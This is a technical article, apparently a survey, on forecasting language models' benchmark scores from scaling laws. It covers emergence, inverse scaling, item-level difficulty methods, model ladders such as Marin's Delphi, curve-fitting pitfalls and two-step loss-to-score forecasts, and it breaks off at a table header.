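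Under the original Chinchilla law, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, a hundredfold increase in compute, roughly halves the excess loss. A model that is good at single skills should therefore be equally good at pairs of skills after one such increase, and at groups of four after two, or 10,000 times the compute. These are lower limits on progress, which could be faster.

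The theory also predicts that models will handle combinations of skills that never occurred in their training text. Ten thousand skills form about 4 × 10^14 groups of four, far more than any training set could cover. Arora and Goyal consider "slow emergence" a more accurate term, since most tasks improve gradually. Their result is a theorem about an idealised body of text. It assumes the scaling law instead of explaining it, and it does not give the compute at which scores on a particular benchmark will start to rise.

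### Percolation

A sharper threshold comes from percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered connections join up into a large network. Take a large number of points and add links between random pairs. If each point has c links on average, the share S of points that belong to the largest connected group satisfies

S = 1 − e^(−c × S)

When c is below 1, the only solution is zero, so the points form many small groups and no large one. When c is above 1, a large group appears and grows quickly as c increases. It contains 18% of the points at c = 1.1, 58% at c = 1.5 and 80% at c = 2.

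In a toy model of learning, the points are concepts and the links are relationships that a language model has learned from its training text. Each question is about two random concepts, and the language model can answer it only if a chain of links in the large group connects them. The chance of that is S², which is zero up to c = 1, then 3% at 1.1, 34% at 1.5 and 63% at 2. The number of learned links grows steadily throughout. In this toy model, a forecaster would have to test single relationships, not just the connecting questions, to see the jump coming.

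Percolation gives a true threshold, unlike the gradual rise that Arora and Goyal derive, even when learning is perfectly smooth and the score has no arbitrary cutoff. But the equation describes random graphs. Applying it to a benchmark such as MMLU would require deciding what counts as a concept and a link, then counting the links inside a trained model. Until someone does that for a real benchmark, percolation shows that smooth learning can produce a jump but gives no reason to expect one on a particular test.

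### Whether a jump deserves the name "emergence"

Complexity science, which studies how large systems behave as wholes, used the word "emergence" long before researchers applied it to language models. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, object that a jump in a score is not emergence in that older sense. In complexity science, a property is emergent if it allows a new and much shorter description of the system that still predicts its behaviour, whether or not the property appears suddenly. For example, engineers can describe a flowing liquid by its pressure and total mass without tracking any molecules.

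Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation that arises with scale, a phase transition that calls for a new description, compressed internal representations, new basic building blocks, and the use of abilities from one task in another. Nearly all of these concern what happens inside the network, so test scores cannot establish them. Their example of a jump in performance without emergence is a program that works only once the programmer adds the last missing loop.

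Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of system. In some, such as crystals, simple parts following simple rules produce complex structure, while others absorb their structure from a complex environment. Language models belong to the second kind because they are trained on vast amounts of human text. In their view, an ability that training built up piece by piece needs no special explanation unless the network has also reorganised itself. A possible example of such reorganisation is a network trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which seems to have formed an internal representation of the board. This did not involve an increase in scale, and Krakauer and colleagues regard even this case as unproven.

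By contrast, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that abilities such as recognising a cat belong to the network as a whole, and that nobody can derive them from the simple arithmetic of its neurons. In his view, this makes them emergent whether or not they appear suddenly. He adds that the network's complexity makes it practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear.

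Havlík and his opponents agree that suddenness is not what makes an ability emergent, so both of their definitions differ from the one that Wei and colleagues introduced. A forecaster doesn't need to settle the definition, but Havlík's remark about prediction matters because it is an empirical claim. The tasks with smooth scores in the study by Du and colleagues are evidence against it as a general rule, since loss closely tracked those scores across models of different sizes.

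### Checks on a suspected jump

Changing the metric is the easiest check because it needs no new training. It helps to count invalid answers first, since a model that has not learned the answer format can score below chance for reasons unrelated to the subject of the test. The next step is to compare a continuous score with that of a model that gives every option the same probability. For the Brier score on four balanced options, this baseline is 0.75, and lower is better. An improvement from 1.2 to 0.8 does not yet show progress on the task, because 0.8 is still worse than this baseline. If the score on the correct answers improves steadily and the models also get better at telling right options from wrong ones, the jump in accuracy probably comes from the threshold in the scoring.

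If the flat stretch remains, the forecaster can plot the target score against loss for models of at least two sizes, with loss measured on the same held-out text. Saved versions from earlier in a training run add more points with little extra compute. If the curves for different sizes bend at the same loss, the forecaster can use the loss law to estimate how much compute the target run needs to get past the bend. At least one model must already be past it, because if every model's loss is still above that level, the forecaster can't tell where the bend is, or whether there is one.

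Repeating training with different random seeds takes more compute, but ten repeats of a model at a thousandth of the target's compute still add only 1% to the compute budget. The repeats are most useful near the model size at which the score first rises. It helps to look at the individual results before averaging them, because an average of 45% may come from ten models that each score about 45%, or from five that score about 90% and five that score close to zero. Even ten failures out of ten do not rule out an ability, since the true success rate could still be as high as about 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. If the results split into two groups, the developer can extrapolate the success rate and the score of the successful runs separately. The forecast for the target run might then be an 80% chance of scoring about 90% and a 20% chance of scoring close to zero, rather than the average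 of 72%, which a single run is unlikely to score.

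## Examining the items: uneven difficulty inside one benchmark

Averaging over a benchmark's questions can mislead a forecaster as much as averaging over training runs. A benchmark usually mixes questions that a small model can answer with questions that only a much larger one can, so its score averages many different curves of accuracy against model size.

Take an invented benchmark of written answers, on which guessing scores zero. On 40% of the items, a model has an even chance of success at 10^20 FLOP of training compute. Another 40% have their midpoint at 10^23 FLOP and the last 20% at 10^26. The chance of solving an item is

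p = 1 / (1 + e^(−3 × (log₁₀ C − m)))

where m is the base-10 logarithm of the item's midpoint. It rises from 5% at a tenth of the midpoint compute to 95% at ten times that compute.

| Compute (FLOP) | Easy items (40%) | Middle items (40%) | Hard items (20%) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 10^20 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 10^21 | 95% | 0.2% | 0% | 38% |
| 10^22 | 99.8% | 5% | 0% | 42% |
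| 10^23 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 60% |
| 10^24 | 100% | 95% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 10^25 | 100% | 99.8% | 5% | 81% |
| 10^26 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

A forecaster whose largest run is just below 10^21 FLOP sees a score that has risen and is now levelling off. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable ceiling fits these runs almost perfectly and puts the ceiling at 40%, because the middle items have so far added less than 0.1 points. The curve therefore predicts 40% at 10^24 FLOP, where the true score is 78%. If the ceiling is instead fixed at 100%, a curve fitted to runs at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 8 × 10^20 FLOP matches the small runs badly and predicts about 97%, which is too high.

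The parts of real benchmarks also improve at different rates. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP each and compared subject areas within MMLU. With one of their three training datasets, the loss at 10^18 FLOP was 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and technology questions. At 10^20 FLOP, by their fit, it was only 3% higher. Such uneven progress may be one reason Lourie and colleagues found regular scaling on only a minority of the tasks they re-examined.

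### Items that get worse with scale

Performance on every item in the invented benchmark improves with compute, but larger models do worse on some real tasks, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks, which they describe in *Inverse Scaling*. They tested 99 submissions on models trained with 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP and awarded 11 prizes, all at the lowest of three levels. In one winning task, the model must copy a sentence that contains a spelling mistake, but larger models more often correct the mistake. Another consists of ordinary exam questions with "not" inserted. Human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of sampled items in every task, so faulty answer keys do not explain the results.

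In a third winner, Hindsight Neglect, the model must decide whether a bet was worth taking. Someone who accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10 has made a bad bet, with an expected loss of $89, even if they win. The prompt first gives several examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. In the final question, a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that has learned to judge by outcomes gets it wrong.

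*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest of these models was trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times as much as any model in the contest. On six tasks, including Hindsight Neglect, scores fell and then rose as the models grew. Scores rose throughout on one task and kept falling on only four. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 also reversed the decline on Hindsight Neglect.

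The Google team tentatively suggests that each task contains an easier "distractor" task. Small models can do neither and guess, medium-sized models do the distractor and score below chance, and large models do the real task. The team did not test this. Each PaLM curve also has only four points, so the upturn can depend on the largest model alone. On the copying task, that model still scored close to or below the smallest one. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining declines flat or U-shaped, so the direction of a trend depends on the prompt as well as on scale. McKenzie and colleagues also found that performance on one task, which required ignoring instructions hidden in the input, improved with scale and then worsened.

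Newer papers still report inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds it in 3.9% to 11.3% of sampled items on five common benchmarks. That share is probably too high, because a search through about 1,500 items will find some on which small models did better by chance. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) offers a better check, listing 13 categories of image questions on which larger models did worse in at least three of four model families.

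### Opposite trends that cancel out

If some items improve while others get worse, the average can stay flat. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, propose this as the explanation for the flat stretch before a jump. They tested 56 published models on six multiple-choice tasks and scored each item as

−(1 − q)²

where q is the correct option's share of the probability on all listed options. To measure an item's difficulty, they averaged this score over all models below the point where accuracy takes off, which for MMLU was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. They then sorted the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups.

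Scores on the hardest questions fell with scale and then rose. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and rose again, and the second rise began at roughly the same compute as the jump in overall accuracy. Before that point the two trends approximately cancelled. Wu and Lo attribute the U-shape on hard questions to distractors. One of their examples asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Models below the jump gave the correct option an average probability of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be right without the "doesn't". But they also gave 29% to an option that is wrong with or without the negation, so overlooking it explains at most part of the errors.

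This way of measuring difficulty could produce much of the pattern by itself. Suppose medium-sized models cannot answer any of the questions but tend to choose option A. Questions whose answer is A will then look easy and the rest hard. Scores in the two groups will move in opposite directions as this tendency grows, and again as it fades and models learn the answers. One question in the easiest group, about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, fits this explanation. Small models are unlikely to have learned the answer, and the average probability they assigned to each option fell in order from 44% on A to 9% on D. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the trends with another would help test this explanation.

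The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used the raw probability of the correct answer instead of its share, the declines disappeared on two of the three tasks they examined most closely. When they used accuracy, the hardest questions fell to near zero and stayed there. Three benchmarks without a jump, including ARC, did not show the opposing trends.

Wu and Lo turned their finding into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. They divide the items into three groups by difficulty, fit one polynomial to the easy group and another to the hard group, and average the two predictions. A straight line fitted to the small models converts the result into accuracy. On MMLU, the method predicted a rise that an ordinary S-shaped fit missed. However, they fitted a parabola to the hard group, and a parabola that has turned upwards keeps rising. More flexible polynomials forecast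 badly, and so did the MMLU fit without the models between about 2 and 3 × 10^22 FLOP. They also decided which models to fit after locating the jump by eye using the larger models, which a forecaster who has only the small models can't do.

### Clustering-On-Difficulty

Slice-and-Sandwich sorts items by a single number. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, instead sort them by how success changes from one model size to the next. Their method, Clustering-On-Difficulty, forecast the scores of a 70-billion-parameter model from eight models with 122 million to 12 billion parameters. The target run took about 27 times as much compute as the largest of these. The method has six steps:

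1. Each small model answers each item 100 times, and so do its saved versions from just before and just after. The share of correct answers is the item's pass rate. Eight pass rates, in order of model size, describe each item.
2. Items that no small model ever solves drop out. A clustering algorithm groups the others by the similarity of their pass rates. It removes items too far from the centre of their group, breaks up groups of fewer than ten and tries again with the leftovers. Between 4% of items (on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU) and 34% (on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks) end up in no group.
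3. Each group gets its own curve, y(C) = g + (1 − g) × e^(−a × C^(−b) − c). Here g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score rises with compute, and c lowers the ceiling.
4. Groups drop out if their fitted curve hardly rises (a ≤ 1 or b ≤ 0.1) or has a very low ceiling (c ≥ 1, which without guessing means at most 37%). The items that remain are the "predictable subset". They make up 53% of BBH, 77% of the mathematics benchmark MATH and 94% of MMLU-Pro.
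5. The forecaster extends each remaining curve to the target compute and averages the results, weighted by group size.
6. A smooth rising curve converts the subset's score into a score on the full benchmark. It has to map 0% to 0% and 100% to 100%, and in between it follows the small models' results. Xu and colleagues also fit it to an "anchor", the published model Qwen2-72B.

The grouping matters because the formula in step 3 is only accurate for similar items. It combines a power law for the loss with the rule that the probability of a correct answer is e^(−loss), and this rule is inaccurate when applied to the average loss of very different items. For example, two items with losses of 0.1 and 3.9 have success rates of 90% and 2%, which average 46%, but applying the rule to their average loss of 2 gives only 14%. For losses of 1.9 and 2.1, the two calculations differ by less than 0.1 percentage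 points.

Across eight benchmarks the average error was 1.55 percentage points and the largest was 2.68. The best of four rival methods, which fits one exponential curve to the whole benchmark, had an average error of 3.10 and a largest error of 6.00.

Much of this advantage comes from the anchor, without which the average error rises to 2.65 points. Qwen2-72B is about as large as the target model and scores similarly. Copying its eight scores as the forecast would have given an average error of 2.6 points, which is also lower than that of all four rival methods. Xu and colleagues gave the anchor to two of those methods. One method's average error fell from 5.17 to 3.60 and the other's stayed almost unchanged at 3.08, so both still did worse than Clustering-On-Difficulty without an anchor. A developer training a model larger than any published one would have no such anchor.

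The error also depends on the clustering algorithm. Standard k-means gave an average error of 3.06. The team compared the algorithms on the same 70-billion-parameter model, so the 1.55 may partly result from picking the best one. On a second target model, which uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, the average error was 3.11 and the largest was 8.11. The method also excludes multiple-choice tests scored by comparing the options' probabilities, the kind that Wu and Lo studied.

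### Item response theory

Psychologists faced the same problem with human exams, where a raw score depends on which questions happen to be on the paper. Item response theory separates the ability of the test taker from the properties of the question. In its two-parameter version, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (θ − z)))

where θ is the test taker's ability, z is the item's difficulty and d is its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weak from strong test takers. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, it is 73% for an item with d = 1 and 95% for an item with d = 3. The invented benchmark above uses this formula, with log₁₀ C as the ability, difficulties of 20, 23 and 26, and d = 3 for every item.

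Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply the theory to forecasting. They found that ability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, which gives

benchmark score ≈ average over items of 1 / (1 + e^(−d × (a × log C + b − z)))

Only a and b depend on the model family, so a forecaster can estimate the item parameters d and z once from earlier models and reuse them. Truong and colleagues replace right-or-wrong results with the probability of the correct option. In a simulation with d fixed at 1, this let them estimate the difficulties accurately from two test takers, whereas right-or-wrong results required at least 64.

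They tested the method on the model suite from *DataDecide*, which covers 25 mixtures of training data at 14 model sizes. They used five mixtures to estimate the item values. For the other 20, they used small models to predict which of any two mixtures would score higher at 1 billion parameters, with only 50 well-chosen questions per benchmark. This worked as well as the conventional method with all the questions on ARC and MMLU, and better on four other benchmarks. It failed on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which they attribute to items of nearly equal difficulty. They report using 99.9% fewer questions, but this compares 50 questions with the 37,682 in all ten benchmarks together. Using 50 questions for each of the ten is a reduction of 98.7%.

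Researchers who know the item values can also predict a model's scores on questions it has never attempted. Truong and colleagues estimated abilities from ARC Easy alone and predicted the scaling curve on the harder ARC Challenge fairly well. This requires both tests to measure the same ability and other models to have already answered the harder one. The formula also assumes that higher ability always moves an item's success rate in the same direction, so it cannot describe a U-shaped item.

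### The items left out

Clustering-On-Difficulty and item response theory both have the least evidence about the hardest items, where a safety team most needs a forecast. Clustering-On-Difficulty removes the items that no small model solves and infers their share of the score from the others. Xu and colleagues note that many of the hardest MATH problems fall outside the predictable subset. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding score also covered only a subset of the problems. In item response theory, if every earlier model has failed an item, right-or-wrong results show only that the item is hard. The probability that models assign to the correct answer can give a more precise estimate of its difficulty, provided that this probability has started to rise.

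In the invented benchmark, a forecaster with runs below 10^21 FLOP might keep only the easy items. The score on those items is 99.8% at 10^22 FLOP and almost 100% at 10^24, while the full score rises from 42% to 78%. No curve that converts the subset's score to the full score can predict that rise, because the subset's score barely changes.

A forecaster can at least work out how much the omitted items could matter. If they make up a share u of the benchmark, and the forecast for the remaining items is s, the full score must lie between

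(1 − u) × s and (1 − u) × s + u

provided that s is right. With 23% of items left out, as on MATH, and a forecast of 60% for the rest, the range is 46% to 69%. Past results on similar benchmarks may justify a narrower range for the average score. For a test of dangerous abilities, the omitted items need a separate forecast, since solving even a few of them could change the decision to release the model while moving the average by less than a point.

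## Training the small models from which to extrapolate

Forecasting any score depends on a ladder of small models. A well-documented example is Delphi, which the open research project Marin released in 2026. It consists of 88 training runs with one recipe, according to *Meta Models* (2026), which re-analysed them. The 81 runs used for extrapolation took between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP each. The largest run took 10^23 FLOP and produced a model with 25 billion parameters. Marin registered its forecast of that model's final loss in advance, and *About Delphi*, the description it published with the model, reports an error of less than 0.2%.

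### Compute budgets and the cost of a ladder

The extrapolation factor is the compute of the target run divided by that of the largest run in the fit. For Delphi it was 333. Suppose that each compute budget in a ladder is r times the one below it, and that the developer trains n models at each budget. With an extrapolation factor of F, the whole ladder costs about

n × r / ((r − 1) × F)

as a share of the target run. The table uses budgets that are a factor of three apart.

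| Extrapolation factor | One model per budget | Ten models per budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 150% |
| 100 | 1.5% | 15% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The largest budget takes two thirds of this compute, so leaving it out would save the most compute, but the largest runs also have the most influence on the direction of the curve. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an online tool that fits curves to Delphi models in a later stage of training, lets users remove these runs. Its predictions for runs at 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP get worse when users remove the largest budget, and the fit breaks down as they remove more budgets. The smallest runs take little compute, but some researchers leave them out of the fit because they do not follow the trend of the rest.

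Delphi has many models at each compute budget because the ladder is also used to find the best model size. The usual method is to train models of several sizes with the same compute, plot their loss against size and look for the lowest point. Some of these models are therefore deliberately too large or too small for their compute. Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* describes one with 6.7 billion parameters and 7 billion training tokens, about one token per parameter. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that its loss will be about 0.10 higher than that of a model with 1.6 billion parameters and 32 billion tokens, which takes roughly the same compute.

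If the 81 runs were spread evenly over their range on a logarithmic scale, they used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in total, or 5% of the target run's compute. Marin's statement that the forecast used 300 times less compute than the target run is therefore true of the largest fitted run, but not of the whole ladder. The team also trained three models at 10^21 FLOP and three at 10^22 to test the law at intermediate scales. These six used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of the target run's compute and several times the ladder's. A test that needs less compute is to fit the law without the runs at the top budget and check how well it predicts them.

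A developer who only has to choose between training datasets may not need a ladder of model sizes. In *DataDecide*, comparing models at a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods the paper tested was more accurate for the same compute.

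### One recipe at every size

The best learning rate changes with the size of the model and the length of training, so models that follow the same recipe don't all have the same settings. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, measured how much this matters with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. The best learning rate was 0.004 for the smallest and 0.001 for the largest. Scaling laws fitted to runs that all used one of these rates were very different from the law fitted to each model's best run. A rate that suits only the largest models handicaps the small ones, which should make the curve look too steep and the forecast too optimistic. A rate that suits only the smallest models should have the opposite effect.

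Searching for the best learning rate at every model size takes a lot of compute, so Marin sets the rate by a rule. Part of the rule multiplies the rate by (2.5 billion / T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens. This factor is 0.74 for the run with 7 billion tokens and 0.19 for the target run, which had 628 billion. The batch size also grew from about 131,000 tokens to 8.4 million, so the target run processed 90 times as much text in 1.4 times as many steps. *Skaling* (2026), another study of loss formulas, also sets learning rate and batch size by a formula at every point of its grid, so that differences in loss do not come from badly chosen settings. But such a rule is also an extrapolation. If it is wrong at the target scale, the large model will do worse than forecast even if the loss curve was right.

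The training data should also stay the same. Delphi used one tokeniser and one mixture of web pages, computer code and mathematical text throughout. Even with a fixed mixture, a long run can use up a source and have to repeat it, and repeated text improves a model less than new text does. If 10% of the mixture comes from a source with 20 billion tokens, for example, a run with 7 billion tokens uses less than a twentieth of that source, but one with 628 billion goes through it about three times. Small runs will not show the effect of this repetition unless they repeat the source equally often.

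Each point in the fit should normally come from a completed run. In Delphi, the learning rate rises over the first 10% of training, stays constant, and then falls to zero over the last 20%. Loss usually drops noticeably in that last phase, so a model saved halfway through looks worse than one that has completed a run of that length. Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size had a similar problem. A developer can save compute by taking a model from the constant phase and running only the final phase, but the result doesn't exactly match a full shorter run, which under Marin's rule would have used a higher learning rate from the start.

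When Li and colleagues added intermediate versions to their fits, the resulting laws were sometimes more stable and closer to the one Hoffmann and colleagues published, but this depended on other choices. Closeness to a published law is weak evidence of accuracy, especially since that law's constants needed correcting.

### Fitting the curve

Fitting means searching for the constants that bring the formula closest to the measured losses. Hoffmann and colleagues squared small errors but gave large ones less weight than squaring would, so that a few bad runs wouldn't dominate the fit. The search can get stuck on a poor solution, so they started it from 4,500 combinations of constants and kept the best result.

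The two sets of Chinchilla constants gave similar predictions for a small model but different ones for a large model, which can happen even when the search for constants succeeds. The table compares two invented laws, A = 1.5 + 2/C^0.1 and B = 1.766 + 1.737/C^0.12, where C is relative compute.

| Relative compute | Loss under A | Loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.500 | 3.503 |
| 10 | 3.089 | 3.084 |
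| 100 | 2.762 | 2.766 |
| 30,000 | 2.213 | 2.270 |

The first three rows are the ladder, where the two laws' predicted losses differ by less than 0.2%. At 300 times the ladder's largest budget, they differ by 0.057. Law B has a higher floor than law A but falls towards it faster, so the two are hard to distinguish over a hundredfold range of compute. Under law A, reaching a loss of 2.27 takes less than half as much compute as under law B.

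*Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found much larger disagreements when it refitted the Chinchilla formula to four published ladders, including Delphi. For each ladder, it searched for other sets of constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest budget, the most optimistic and most pessimistic sets differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Part of this range arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit, leaving errors 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But a better search does not always remove the disagreement. On an artificial ladder, two fits within 1% of the lowest possible error still differed by a factor of 75.

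These factors correspond to smaller differences in loss, because loss changes slowly with compute. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, reducing compute from 10^23 FLOP to a fourteenth of that raises the loss by 0.13, or about 6%. This is still about thirty times the error Marin reports for its forecast.

Researchers also have to choose which formula to fit. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fits two kinds to the Chinchilla runs with up to 4 billion parameters and uses them to predict the larger runs. The average error is 1.34% for a version of the usual power law and 0.79% for a quadratic function of the logarithms. This extrapolation is much shorter than Delphi's, and a quadratic eventually changes direction, so the quadratic's advantage may not last at 300 times the compute.

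Researchers often take a similar shortcut when choosing model size. They fit a parabola to the losses at one compute budget and use its lowest point as the best size. The true curve is not a parabola, and Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, find that this biases the estimated best size even when the data contain no noise. For Meta's Llama 3, they estimate that the bias leads to too small a model, a misallocation worth 6.5% of the training budget, or $1.4 million.

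Li and colleagues refitted three sets of runs while changing one decision at a time:

- Runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter led to a recommended ratio below 18 for large models, and runs with at least 22 led to one above 22. The selection of runs had largely determined the answer.
- Removing the largest models also shifted the recommended ratio considerably.
- Leaving out the embedding parameters, which turn each token into numbers the network can process, changed the law substantially for one set of runs, and the disagreement grew with scale. Replacing a full count of operations by 6 × N × D made no visible difference.
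- On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a search that started from the constants published in 2022 ended almost where it began, although a wider search found a better fit.

Changing the measure of error mattered less than most of the other decisions, but the recommendations still varied widely. Readers of a scaling study often cannot check the effects of these decisions. Of the 51 papers that Li and colleagues surveyed, only 19 came with analysis code, and most did not meaningfully test their scaling law. Most of the papers that reported the number of data points had fewer than 50.

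### How accurate the Delphi forecast was

An error of 0.2% in the loss is small but not negligible. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, changing compute by about 11% at 10^23 FLOP changes the loss by the same amount.

*Meta Models* compares several forecasts for all seven of Delphi's larger runs. Marin's forecasts missed the loss by 0.018 on average, which at 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.6 times the compute. The forecast for the largest run missed by 0.2%, which is at most 0.006 for a loss between 2 and 3. If both errors refer to the same loss, that forecast was at least about three times as accurate as the average. Errors normally grow with the extrapolation factor, so luck probably contributed to the 0.2% result.

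However, the choice of method mattered more than luck. The plain Chinchilla formula, fitted to the same 81 runs, missed by 0.149 on average, eight times as much as Marin, possibly because it was also fitted to the models of deliberately bad size. *Meta Models* proposes a machine-learning method that corrects the formula's errors and lowers the average miss to 0.009. But that method missed the largest run by 0.032, and the paper tested it after the results existed.

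Marin has since registered another forecast at the same compute. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) predicts a loss of 2.252 for a model that uses 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. According to the summary published with the post, the model achieved a lower loss than predicted, which is still a forecasting error.

### Borrowing the step from loss to score

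Marin also forecast Delphi's scores on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Marin could not make these forecasts from the ladder alone, because accuracy stays close to chance below about 10^21 FLOP and the largest fitted runs used less than a third of that.

The team therefore used the ladder only to forecast continuous scores, which were the log-probabilities of the options for multiple-choice questions and bits per byte for written answers. To convert these scores into accuracy, Marin fitted an S-shaped curve to models from outside the ladder. Marin's evaluation suite includes published models from the Qwen 3, Llama and OLMo 2 families.

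This conversion assumes that a Delphi model and an outside model with the same continuous score also answer the same share of questions correctly. That may not hold if the outside models were trained on much more text that resembles the benchmark, or learned its answer format in later training. The 0.2% error therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts, which also depend on the outside models.

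### Benchmark noise and sample size

Even a perfectly trained ladder gives noisy benchmark scores, because a benchmark contains a limited number of items. If its n items are a random sample of similar questions, and the model would get a share p of all such questions right, the standard error of its score is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

At 30% accuracy, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for 200 items and 0.46 points for 10,000. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 36% with 200 items and 29% to 31% with 10,000. Fifty times as many items reduce the error only by a factor of seven. On four-option questions, where guessing scores 25% on average, a score of 30% on 10,000 items is overwhelming evidence that a model does better than guessing, but the same score on 200 items is not good evidence. HumanEval, with its 164 problems, has a standard error of 3.6 points at this accuracy.

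The error matters most when it is large compared with the change in score from one budget to the next. Suppose the true score rises from 30% to 32% between two budgets. With 200 items and independent errors, the larger model would score lower about a third of the time. The real figure is somewhat smaller because both models answer the same questions, so an unusually hard selection lowers both scores.

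Repeated attempts make scores on written answers more precise, but only up to a point. Suppose a model solves half of 200 items 10% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Averaging ten attempts per item instead of one reduces the standard error of its score on these items from 2.9 points to 0.9. As an estimate of how the model would do on all similar questions, the ten-attempt score still has a standard error of 1.7 points, because another 200 items might be easier or harder. A forecaster who only has to predict the score on this benchmark can ignore the variation between sets of items, but a safety team that wants to know what the model can do has to account for it.

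The formula also leaves out variation from training. Heineman and colleagues observed a 1.7-point range on ARC Challenge among saved versions of one model answering the same questions, so the selection of items cannot explain it. Their signal-to-noise ratio is a useful check before fitting anything. If a score typically moves by two points between the last few versions of a model but only one point between neighbouring budgets, the developer should average several versions, add items or switch to a continuous score. Training more models at the same budgets would also reduce the noise, but is usually the most expensive remedy.

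## Forecasting in two steps: from compute to loss, from loss to score

Marin forecast Delphi's benchmark scores in two steps, first predicting a loss from compute and then a score from that loss. This method can predict a score even when it has barely started to rise in the small models.

### The procedure and its formulas

1. Train a ladder, and measure every model's task loss and its score on the benchmark.
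2. Fit a loss law to the completed runs. The usual choice is L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, with L now standing for task loss. If every run has the same number of tokens per parameter, L(C) = E + A/C^a is enough.
3. Fit an S-shaped conversion curve to the pairs of loss and score: score = g + (h − g) / (1 + e^(k × (L − L₀))). Here g is the score from guessing, h is the highest score the curve can reach, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets the steepness.
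4. Put the target run's size and data into the loss law, and put the resulting loss into the conversion curve.

The conversion curve, unlike the loss law, can also be fitted to checkpoints from partway through a training run, because fitting it requires only pairs of loss and score.

Take an invented benchmark with four options per question, on which

L = 0.5 + 1/C^0.155 and score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(6 × (L − 0.9)))

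where C is relative compute.

| Relative compute | Task loss | Score | Change in score if the loss is 0.03 lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% | +0.4 points |
| 10 | 1.2 | 36% | +1.8 points |
| 370 | 0.9 | 63% | +3.4 points |
| 2,400 | 0.8 | 73% | +3.0 points |

Suppose the ladder ends at a relative compute of 10. A straight line through its two scores, plotted against the logarithm of compute, predicts about 49% at a relative compute of 370. The two-step forecast gives the correct 63% if both fits are right.

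The last column shows how the conversion magnifies errors in the loss. The curve is steepest at L₀, where an error of 0.01 in the loss moves the score by (h − g) × k / 4 points, or about 1.1 in this example. The curve is almost flat at the small models' losses, so a forecast can closely match the scores of all the models in the ladder and still be several points off at the target.

The conversion curve can also be wrong, because a ladder that covers only the bottom of the curve contains almost no information about the top. A curve with a ceiling of 70% instead of 100% can match the true curve's scores at losses of 1.5 and 1.2 and differ from it by only about 0.1 points in between. But it predicts 55% at a loss of 0.9 and 61% at 0.8.

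### Four tests of the method

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks, using the loss on general web text and the formula

error rate = ε − k × e^(−γ × L)

where ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Meta forecast the ARC Challenge score of its largest Llama 3 model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. It used task loss, which it extrapolated as a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and an S-shaped conversion curve.

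In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast the scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on each of eight benchmarks. Their ladder of small models had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained for four different lengths of time. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) also made forecasts for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. Their method, FLP, converts loss into score with a straight line.

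| Forecast | Extrapolation factor | Loss used | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
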